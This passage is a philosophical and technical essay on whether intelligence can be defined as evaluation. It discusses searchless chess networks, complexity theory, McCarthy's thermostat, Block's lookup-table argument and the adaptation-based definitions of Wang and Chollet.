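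Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to play chess without search. The network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. It reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people playing fast games on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. (A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points.) They suggest that the ratings may differ because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups of opponents have differently calibrated ratings, and because programs punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely.

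Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs, which shows how much search adds to the same network:

| Program | Plays the policy's first choice | Scores the result of each legal move | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, with 0.05 seconds for each legal move | – | – | 2711 |

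AlphaZero gains 478 points and Leela 440 when they search instead of scoring every move once. The programs differ in training and in the information they receive, so comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons within a column.

The network plays without search, but it learned from the results of search. Its training data came from Stockfish, which used search to estimate the chance of winning for each of 15.3 billion combinations of a position and a move. This would have taken about 8,900 days on a single processor. The network compresses the results into an evaluator, and it does more than remember them, since almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the data.

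In an overwhelming position, the network may score several moves near 100%, and it cannot distinguish a checkmate in three from one in five, as a perfect evaluator would have to. It may therefore switch plans from one move to the next and let a won game end in a draw. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the top five all scored above 99%, so the program they tested sometimes used search.

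Later networks play better without search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report a rating of 2385 for a network that scores each legal move, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the network of Ruoss and colleagues. The newer network reaches 2347 when it plays its policy's first choice, using about a thirtieth of the older network's computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) claims that a later Leela network reaches grandmaster strength with its policy alone. It reports a 5–0 win against a human player rated above 2100, but that is weak evidence, since grandmasters are usually rated several hundred points higher.

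The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, taken from a computer chess list in April 2026. These ratings use a different scale from those above.

More search does not always make up for a poor evaluator. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the game at +7 in its favour, when +3 already means a win more than 99% of the time. Monroe and Chalmers showed the position to their network, which put the probability of a draw at 76% without any search. They chose this example to display their network's strengths, and they had also trained the network that Leela was using. The example still shows that even a very large search can stop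 before it reaches the evidence it needs.

A policy network is difficult to classify as a generator or an evaluator. It produces a move, as a generator does, but by giving every possible move a probability, which in effect ranks them. The two roles differ only when there are too many options to rank. If the list is short, anything that ranks the options correctly can also produce the best one by choosing the one it ranked first.

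### When checking is easier than finding

Anyone can check in a few seconds that 11, 27 and 62 add up to 100, but finding them among the numbers 11, 18, 27, 39, 46 and 62 takes longer. Six numbers have 64 possible selections, counting the empty one, and each further number doubles the total. With sixty numbers, trying every selection at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years, while checking a proposed selection would still take fewer than sixty additions.

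This is the subset-sum problem, and some methods are much faster than trying every subset. One splits the sixty numbers in half, lists the billion or so sums each half can make, and looks for a sum from each half that together equal the target. But nobody has found a method that stays fast as both the list and the numbers in it get longer.

Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a method can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast method can check. Subset sum is in NP because the selection itself is the proof. If P equals NP, every problem in NP can also be solved by a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, but no one has proved it. Subset sum is among the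 hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

If P and NP differ, being able to recognise a correct answer does not always mean being able to find one in a reasonable time. The padlock example showed the same thing, but only because a padlock reveals nothing about a wrong code. In subset sum, the solver has all the numbers and the complete test, and may still have no practical way to find the answer.

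The difficulty disappears if the evaluator can determine whether an incomplete selection can still lead to 100. We would first test 62, which it would accept, leaving 38 to find. It would then reject 46 and 39, accept 27, reject 18 and accept 11. This takes six tests, and a list of sixty numbers would take sixty. An evaluator that did each test quickly would therefore give us a fast way to find solutions, but nobody knows how to build one. Although checking a finished selection takes only a little addition, judging an incomplete one is essentially as hard as solving the whole problem.

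The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that such differences matter to philosophy as well as to engineering. In one of his examples, we try to break the record for the largest known prime number by naming "the first prime larger than that one". The phrase picks out exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, yet nobody would say that we know which number it is. Aaronson suggests that we don't know it because we lack a fast method, with a proof that it works, for getting from the description to the digits. A test that only one option can pass describes that option in much the same way, so we can have the test without having found the option.

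### When judging is harder than producing

In other cases, evaluation is the hard part. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a moment, but deciding from 8,633 alone whether it has a prime factor below 90 takes more work. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but no known method lets ordinary computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

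The example also shows that the difficulty of evaluation depends on what the evaluator receives. If it receives the two factors and their product, it can check them with one multiplication. It can also tell quickly whether a number is prime, without finding its factors. These are different evaluations, though they concern the same number.

Theories about how computing time grows with the size of the input do not apply to ordinary chess, because its board is finite and a complete table could in principle hold the value of every position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein therefore considered chess on boards of any size, without the fifty-move rule. In 1981 they proved that any method of deciding which side can force a win takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Setting up a position or making a legal move remains easy. A perfect evaluator, which would make search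 unnecessary, exists as a mathematical function, but no fast program can compute it for chess on these boards.

Evaluation can also be beyond anyone's present ability. A few lines of code can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is false. It takes a minute to write, but nobody has been able to determine whether it ever stops.

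Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose that a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

Evaluating can therefore be as easy as comparing four digits, as hard as solving the problem itself, or impossible for any machine. Verifying an answer can be easier or harder than generating one, depending on the task, and researchers have since measured this gap in language models. Defining intelligence as the ability to evaluate leaves out most of what we would need to know, namely which options the evaluator judges, by what standard and at what stage.

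These results give a precise measure of difficulty, but only for whole families of questions. This limits their use to a defender who wants to exclude the lock by counting only difficult evaluations. Suppose a program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one. Mathematicians have been unable to settle whether it ever stops for nearly three centuries. If one box has "stops" painted on it and another has "runs forever", one of them gives the correct verdict, and it is simpler than a padlock. Difficulty can exclude such a box only if the evaluator must also be right about many programs.

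## Thermostats and lookup tables: the objection from trivial cases, from 1979

A box with "stops" painted on it always gives the same verdict. A thermostat is nearly as simple, but its verdict changes with the room's temperature. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, argued that people can legitimately say a thermostat has beliefs. He chose this example partly to provoke those who thought it was sloppy to talk about machines having beliefs.

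### A thermostat with three beliefs

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the set temperature and off when it is a degree warmer. In between, it leaves the heating as it is. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heating is on. It also doesn't understand the idea of "too cold", because those words belong to the language of the person describing it. The three beliefs are the verdicts of an evaluator that compares one number with two thresholds.

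McCarthy set criteria for judging descriptions that ascribe beliefs to a system. The beliefs should be consistent, and they should come from observation or follow from other beliefs. The system should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two descriptions explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone gets none, because beliefs would not help to explain anything it does.

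McCarthy conceded that nobody needs the idea of belief to understand a thermostat, but the idea has a small benefit. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and "it believes the room is too cold" describes a state they can all be in. Such descriptions also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house overheated, McCarthy wondered whether one thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or another that the water was. Neither was wrong. The valve was stuck, and nothing in the system registered that a controller had tried and failed to shut off the hot water. McCarthy imagined a better system that would know whether its actions had worked. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), he planned to go on elaborating the thermostat until it became hard to describe without mental terms.

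This resembles the reply that a lock is intelligent to a tiny degree, since the thermostat is at the bottom of a scale that rises in small steps. But McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time and did not say that a thermostat is intelligent.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) denied that thermostats have even beliefs. He argued that people speak metaphorically when they say an automatic door "knows" when to open, because tools serve our purposes and we naturally describe them as if the purposes were theirs. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and a "hunk of metal on the wall" has no such states. If it had beliefs, so would telephones and light switches, and minds would be everywhere. Searle held that a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, so a theory that implies both have beliefs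 has failed.

Searle admits that he gives no argument for his claim that thermostats have no beliefs. But his complaint about explanation does not depend on that claim, and it also applies to the evaluation thesis. If anything with a threshold evaluates, the fact that people evaluate barely explains why they are intelligent. McCarthy's criteria distinguish thermostats from stones, but Searle wanted a way to distinguish people from thermostats.

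### When it helps to speak of beliefs and goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for when such descriptions are justified. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone taking the physical stance would trace the electric currents. Someone taking the design stance would use their knowledge of the program to work out what it is designed to do in the current position. An opponent taking the intentional stance would assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and work out its best move. Against a machine like Deep Blue, only the intentional stance is practical during a game.

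For Dennett, something has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour and we could not have made the same predictions more easily without it. In *True Believers* (1981) he considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we knew that already. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "it believes the room is too cold" predicts little more than "it switches on below 19 degrees". Dennett still sided with McCarthy and counted it as a believer of the simplest kind. He pointed out that the same device could control the water level in a tank, so very little about it makes its beliefs concern rooms. Adding sensors and ways to act ties its states more closely to one subject.

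Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), used Dennett's idea to decide what counts as having a goal. His commentary *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (2020) starts from McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. For Sutton, a system has a goal if it is more useful to understand it in terms of outcomes than of mechanisms, so whether it has one can depend on the observer. For someone who wants a warm bedroom, it is more useful to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 19 degrees, while a plumber fixing a stuck valve has to think about the mechanism. A falling stone has no goal in this sense, even though it reliably reaches the ground, because treating that as its goal would wrongly predict that it would roll off a ledge that stopped it halfway.

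An evaluator needs a standard, and Sutton's test gives a reason to attribute that standard to the device and not only to the person who set the dial. But both tests depend on what helps an observer understand or predict behaviour, so they leave open how to describe a machine that behaves exactly like an intelligent person using a very simple method.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described such a machine in 1981. His target was the idea behind the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges can be gullible, so Block first improved the idea. He considered a definition on which a system is intelligent if it is capable of giving sensible replies to whatever anyone might type. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason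 at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument against the definition runs as follows:

1. A typist can produce only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible. A very large team could, in principle, pick them out and record them.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.
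4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
5. All it does is match strings, which gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

The machine also seems to remember things. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a judge who gives his name as Pradeep and asks for it again later. The machine types "Pradeep" without having stored the name. Its table contains separate conversations for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, and the judge's first message determines which one the machine follows.

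In Block's story the programmers did the judging earlier, when they used "imagination and judgment" to decide which strings are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares this with a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters thought of the brilliant moves that Jones plays.

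This part of the story fits the evaluation thesis surprisingly well. Listing every string that someone could type takes no intelligence, just as generating Ashby's random sequences took none. The table is valuable because somebody rejected nearly all of those strings. A defender of the thesis can say that the machine lacks intelligence because it plays no part in rejecting them.

The difficulty returns if the table stores verdicts instead of replies. Suppose it lists every possible chess position with its true value, or every 500-character argument with a correct verdict on whether it is valid. This table is a far better evaluator than any person. Its verdicts cover a huge range of questions, many of them hard, so it also meets two of the conditions that a defender might add to exclude the lock. If the table is not intelligent, the strong form of the thesis is false even with those conditions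 added.

The defender could object that such a table only reports someone else's evaluations. But then "evaluate" has to mean reaching a verdict in a suitable way, and the definition is incomplete until it specifies which ways are suitable. Block had the same trouble, since he said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and that he wished he could say more about what richness is.

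### How large the table would be

Suppose the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn. By the fifth turn there would be 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences of remarks, each needing its own reply. At fifty bytes each, the replies would fill 50,000 one-terabyte disks. By the tenth turn there would be 10³⁰ sequences.

Real judges have much more choice. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's test contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so the number of strings depends only on the judge's fifty sentences. On the same assumptions, that number is about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store.

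McDermott allows messages of up to 500 characters and finds about 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. Limiting the judge mostly to the 10,000 commonest words still leaves about 10³⁶⁷. Fifty exchanges raise this to the fiftieth power, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but at this size the discrepancy makes no difference to his argument.)

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, instead calculated how long a conversation a table of a given size could cover. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and each word carries five bits of information, which is a low estimate. A minute of talk then carries 1,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible minutes of conversation. Each further second multiplies the number by about 100,000. Shieber allowed only one bit of storage for each possible conversation. In most of his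 calculations he also assumed that a machine could store a bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which he calls a gross overestimate.

| Radius of the store | Storage density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| One mile | A terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| One mile | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| About that of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
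| About that of the universe | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |

If the universe were ten times older and its radius ten times larger, the table could cover 0.6 seconds more. The last figure also ignores the time signals take to cross the store. When Shieber includes this delay, no table of any size can cover more than about 27 seconds.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The idea that such a machine would need too many parts is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes René Descartes, who held that reason is a universal instrument, but that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each action. He concluded that, for practical purposes, no machine could have enough organs to act as reason makes us act in all the situations of life.

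Block replies that the table only needs to be logically possible. A definition has to hold in every case that makes sense, so an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. Pruss (2024) restates the argument with a table that lists whatever a particular person, Alice, would answer to each sequence of questions. Nobody needs to know the answers, and Pruss grants that the machine would need more memory than the universe could hold.

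The reply succeeds against a definition of intelligence, but not against the use of conversation as evidence of intelligence. In a mailing-list message, *Humongous Lookup Table*, Mitchell Porter (1997) compares the Turing Test to a thermometer. Rising mercury is good evidence that a liquid is hot, even though being hot is not the same as making mercury rise, and other things can make it rise too. On Shieber's figures, anything that converses sensibly for an hour in the actual world is not looking up complete conversations.

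Block suggested that a smaller machine might do as well as most people by combining a few stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA. That program had about 200 lines and imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, so a sentence about the user's father might trigger the question of what else came to mind about him. McDermott rejects the suggestion, arguing that to make the table small enough to build, a programmer would have to deal with grammar, knowledge and the way a conversation moves between topics, and that a program that did all this would no longer be trivial.

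How much an impossible counterexample counts against a definition also depends on what the definition is for. Carnap allows a scientific concept to depart from ordinary usage if it is fruitful enough. Block considers a similar defense of the definition he attacks, that it could be a reconstruction of the everyday idea which helps psychologists build theories. He says this defense would have some force if anyone had given a reason to expect such help. The same applies to the evaluation thesis. If it led to useful laws about people, animals and real machines, its failure on a lookup table larger than the universe would matter little. Without such laws, its defenders have no good reason to dismiss the table.

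### Where the judgment came from

We would need to explain how a table came to give sensible replies to everything. Block says that if programmers wrote it, they supplied the intelligence. He also considers a table created by a cosmic accident. Nobody would have judged its replies, but Block holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. His objection is therefore to how the machine works when it answers, and the programmers' work only explains why its replies look intelligent.

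McDermott describes a third way such a table could arise. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind, and people accept it as intelligent. Programmers often speed up software by calculating results in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could, in principle, do this to the whole model, leaving only a table of what it would say in every conversation of up to an hour. No person would have thought of the replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the optimised version with them too, so we cannot dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

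This shows that "it only looks things up" is a weaker objection than it sounds, since storing results is an ordinary way to speed up a program. But it doesn't show that a program remains intelligent when lookup replaces its computation. A printed multiplication table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, but it does not multiply. McDermott's case is also a poor counterexample to the weak form of the evaluation thesis, which says that intelligence requires evaluation. If the table were intelligent, it might be an intelligent thing that evaluates nothing beyond whether two strings are the same, but few people would call it plainly intelligent.

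### Efficiency as part of the concept

The table uses an enormous amount of memory instead of thinking. Dennett suggested to Block that the definition include Newell and Simon's point about avoiding search. A system would then be intelligent if it replied sensibly without letting its use of resources explode. Dowe and Hájek, in the papers McDermott cites, similarly ask that a program passing the test be reasonably small, so that it has compressed what it knows about the world.

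Block makes three objections. The new condition is about what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted his main conclusion. The condition is also ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his table might qualify, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not. Finally, he thinks the condition is ad hoc and that other counterexamples will satisfy it. He imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in their body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation doesn't cause an explosion.

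A defender of the evaluation thesis can accept the first objection, because the thesis does not have to be about behaviour alone. Shieber's figures weaken the second, since a pure table can postpone the explosion for less than a minute, while people postpone it for a lifetime. The charge of being ad hoc is unfair to Newell and Simon, who drew their conclusion from problem-solving programs before Block published his argument. The particle computer is much harder to dismiss than a table, because it recreates everything that happens in the person's brain, including any evaluating. Block says only that it is "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his case is incomplete.

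Requiring efficiency does not exclude the thermostat, which evaluates the temperature with just a metal strip and a switch. Some authors have proposed defining optimisation as what a system achieves divided by the resources it uses. Definitions of this kind need some other way to keep such simple devices near the bottom of the scale.

### Which repair answers which objection

The thermostat and the lookup table are both meant to show that evaluating is not enough for intelligence, but they fall short of intelligence for different reasons. The thermostat makes only one comparison, which would be too little even if it took place in a human brain. The table does enough, but in the wrong way, by looking up stored answers. A change to the evaluation thesis can therefore resolve one objection without resolving the other.

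| Repair to the thesis | The thermostat | The lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence comes in degrees | Accepted, with a very low score | Would score above any person |
| Only hard evaluations count | Excluded | Included, if the difficulty lies in the question; excluded, if the system must do the work itself |
| The evaluator must handle many kinds of question | Excluded | Included |
| The evaluator must use resources efficiently | Included | Excluded |
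| The evaluator must learn | Excluded | Seems to learn during the stored hour, but its entries never change |
| The evaluator must work out its own verdicts | Included, since it responds to the room | Excluded |

Adding a learning requirement to the definition looks like the simplest repair, because it could exclude both thermostats and lookup tables. It does so only if learning means a lasting change in the system itself. If a tester teaches the table a new game and then plays it with the table, the table's play will improve, because it already contains conversations in which a pupil learns the game. The test would show that the table can't learn only if it ran longer than the hour of conversation the table stores.

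Otherwise the defender needs two conditions, such as breadth and efficiency. Intelligence would then be the ability to evaluate well across many kinds of question with limited resources. This excludes the padlock, the thermostat and the table, but it doesn't specify how many kinds of question are enough or how limited the resources must be. It also loses much of the simplicity that made the strong form attractive. A critic can ask whether evaluation is still what excludes the trivial cases, since adding breadth and efficiency to "achieving goals" or "predicting" would exclude many of the trivial cases for those definitions too.

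## Intelligence as adaptation, from 1995

If an evaluator must learn to count as intelligent, the padlock and the ordinary thermostat do not qualify. Some researchers go further and define intelligence by learning itself. Binet had treated judging and adapting as one faculty, but François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes Binet's sentence about "adapting one's self to circumstances" with an ellipsis in place of the word "judgment".

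### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Pei Wang first published his definition in 1995. He calls an information-processing system intelligent if it can adapt to its environment even though it has "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly. Resources are insufficient when it has such a procedure but lacks the time or memory to run it. For example, a chess program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but this would take too long.

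Wang divides this into three conditions. The system is finite, so it has to manage its speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is open, meaning that nobody has restricted in advance what it may have to do or learn. Without openness, a system with limited resources could cope by accepting only tasks it already knew how to do.

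Wang takes adaptation to mean using past experience to predict the future and allocate limited resources. This happens within the lifetime of one system, so the evolution of a species does not count. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he calls intelligence "the experience-driven form of adaptation".

Wang's definition excludes a fixed evaluator, however accurate. He says that the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", rather than failing to solve problems, and he calls such an ability instinct in animals and computation in computers. A padlock has such an ability, and so does a table that lists the true value of every chess position, since experience doesn't change the table even though it is always right. AlphaZero adapted while it was training against itself. Once training stops, its network gives the same position the same value every time, so by Wang's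 criterion the finished network only computes.

Wang holds that intelligence is useful in environments that change, but not too fast. In a stable environment, a fixed system is usually simpler and more efficient than an adaptive one, and in a completely unpredictable environment neither works. A critic might say that any system that solves a problem must have had enough knowledge and time to do so. Wang replies that what matters is the knowledge and time the system has when it starts on the problem.

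Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation even if it fails. A roulette player who changes his bets after every spin, based on the numbers so far, therefore seems to be adapting, although his results never improve. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. For example, a doctor may read X-rays almost without error but have stopped improving years ago. Most people would still call her work intelligent, and it consists largely of evaluation.

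### Chollet's formula

Chollet also separates intelligence from skill, but he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. He argues that developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a more general ability, because the person had to learn the game. We cannot infer this about a chess program, whose developers may have supplied the skill.

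He therefore distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games could be an intelligent system, and the trained network for one game would be a skill program. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with Chollet. It defines a skill as the ability to achieve a specific goal under specific known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create skills. It adds that intelligence is therefore itself a higher-order skill.

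In simplified symbols, one task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

V × S × D / (P + E)

V is the value people place on the task, and S is the level of skill the system reaches. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and E for experience. D is the difficulty of generalisation, or how far the task goes beyond what the training covers. The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. For each task, it weights the possible courses of training by their probability, so a system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets about half the credit.

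Chollet measures P, E and D against the shortest program that can do the task well enough:

- P is the share of that program that the initial system already supplies.
- E is the sum of the relevant and new information in each training step, divided by the program's length. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same information many times.
- D is the share still missing for someone who has the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. (Chollet's prose at one point describes the share that is not missing, but his formula gives this one.)

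D can be above zero because the shortest rule that fits past data may discard information the learner needs later. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, false at −0.75 and true at 0.15. The short rule "true if x is above 0" fits both, but it fails on a third point, at −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

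Learning in this example also requires evaluation. Both programs pass every test on the first two points, so the learner has to estimate which will keep working. In Chollet's scheme, the task supplies the scores, much as Newell and Simon made the test part of the problem. The learner still needs its own evaluator, but Chollet gives no separate credit for it.

### Ten examples or ten thousand

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. Both start with a fifth of the solution built in, so P = 0.2, and the task has D = 0.5. Each of the fast learner's 10 examples adds 8% of the solution, so E = 0.8. The slow learner absorbs so little that each example still contains unlearned material amounting, on average, to 4% of the solution, so E = 400 over 10,000 examples. The table sets V and S to 1 and includes three more systems with the same skill. All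 the figures are invented.

| System | Examples | P | E | D | D / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.00125 |
| Fast learner with 9,990 blank examples added | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most of the solution built in | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All of the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

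The fast learner scores about 400 times as high as the slow one, rather than 1,000 times, because the formula counts information instead of examples. For the same reason, the blank examples don't lower the fast learner's score. Chollet makes this point with two learners who need 10 and 100 steps of the same training. He counts all 100 steps for the slower learner, but doesn't count the other 90 against the faster one, which learns nothing from them.

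Built-in knowledge lowers the score in two ways. It raises P and limits D, because a system that starts with 95% of the solution can have at most 5% left to find. If the whole solution is built in, as with the padlock or a complete table of chess positions, D is zero and so is the score. Chollet therefore excludes a perfect fixed evaluator as firmly as Wang does, though he would also give the roulette player a score of zero, since the player never acquires a skill. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) points out that Chollet and Wang may not mean the same thing by "adapt". It accepts Chollet's view that an intelligent agent must cope with surprises nobody could list in advance, but prefers a meaning closer to Wang's.

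The same arithmetic explains Chen's complaint that children would outrank adults. If a child and an adult each take ten rounds to learn a new card game, the adult gets a lower score because she already knew similar games and had less to work out. Chollet can reply that the adult's knowledge is skill, which he regards as separate from intelligence. But most people would count some of what an adult has learned, such as how to weigh evidence, as part of her intelligence.

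No general method can find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly. In practice, Chollet recommends taking systems that start with similar knowledge and comparing how much experience they need to reach the same level on tasks they can all learn. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. For each puzzle, the solver sees about three solved examples and has to construct the answer to a new one.

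*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this approach may define general intelligence too narrowly, around one class of abstract puzzle, so that the benchmark measures aptitude for that class. The objection is stronger against the benchmark than against the formula, which works with any scope. But nobody can calculate the formula, so it has to rely on some benchmark, and whoever designs that benchmark chooses the scope.

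### A thermostat that learns

Suppose a thermostat has to bring a room from 15 to 19 degrees by seven in the morning. Its initial estimate is that the room warms by one degree an hour, so on the first night it switches on at three. The room warms by two degrees an hour and is ready at five. The thermostat records the new rate and starts at five the next night. If the owner then insulates the room and it warms by four degrees an hour, the thermostat is early for one more night and then starts at six. It adapts, because it changes its behaviour in response to experience and does better as a result, but few people would call it intelligent.

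The thermostat is finite and works to a deadline, so Wang can exclude it only by the condition of openness, on the grounds that nobody can ask it to do anything except heat a room. But he accepts that every system is limited in the signals it can recognise, and he requires openness only for tasks in a form that the system accepts. The thermostat accepts a temperature and a time, and it will attempt any combination of the two. To exclude it, Wang would need to say how varied the acceptable tasks must be, which would make breadth part of the definition. He could also point out that an intelligent system, in his account, puts together a new process for each problem, while the thermostat repeats the same calculation every night, dividing degrees by the heating rate.

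Chollet's formula gives a more precise answer. Suppose the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long and the heating rate takes up eight of them. The engineer supplied everything else, so P = 0.992. If the room never changes, the shortest program that did perfectly in training already contains the right rate and will keep working. D, the difficulty of generalisation, is then zero, so the thermostat scores zero even though it learned. If the room does change, neither D nor the score can exceed 0.008, compared with a score of 0.5 for the fast learner above.

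How much breadth affects the score depends on the scope. If the scope is 1,000 equally valuable household tasks and the thermostat can learn only one of them, its average score falls to at most 0.000008. But Chollet also says that a fair comparison should use tasks that both systems can learn. This is the only task that both a thermostat and a person can learn, and the thermostat may well need fewer nights to learn it.

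Chollet accepts that the choice of scope is subjective. He values tasks that matter to people, and he reserves the word "intelligence" for extreme generalisation, the ability to cope with entirely new tasks across a wide range. That use of the word excludes the thermostat, but the formula itself sets no cut-off. The formula does provide the kind of scale needed to defend calling a padlock slightly intelligent. Ashby's count of bits ranked the padlock above a man choosing a plumber, whereas Chollet's formula puts simple devices at or near the bottom if the scope is wide.

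### Memory loss and fixed weights

A definition based on adaptation may also exclude too much. Suppose an engineer can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury. She can still follow a conversation, find the flaw in a design and learn the rules of a new puzzle, but she forgets all of it within an hour. Her abilities stay constant over weeks, which seems to fit Wang's description of the opposite of intelligence, yet we would still call her intelligent.

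A large language model, a neural network that produces text, raises a similar problem. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed while people use it. A user can still invent a code, put a few worked examples in the prompt and ask for the next one. The model may get it right without any change to its weights, but in a new conversation the user has to supply the examples again.

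One answer is that both do adapt, but only for a short time. The engineer uses what she heard a minute ago, and Wang does not specify in his definition how long a change must last. For simplicity, Chollet's scheme starts every system on each new task with only its built-in knowledge, so a memory that lasts an hour is long enough for any task that takes less. He adds that the scheme could be extended to learning over a lifetime, in which case the engineer would fall behind.

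Whether this answer helps the language model depends on what we count as the system. If the system is only the weights, nothing in it changes. Chollet's examples suggest this reading, since in them the finished network is a skill program and only the training procedure is intelligent. If the system also includes the conversation, its state changes with every example. We count the engineer's short-term memory as part of her, so it would be inconsistent to leave the conversation out of the model. But the weights then count as priors, and if the invented code resembles thousands in the training data, the model had little left to work out and should get a low score.

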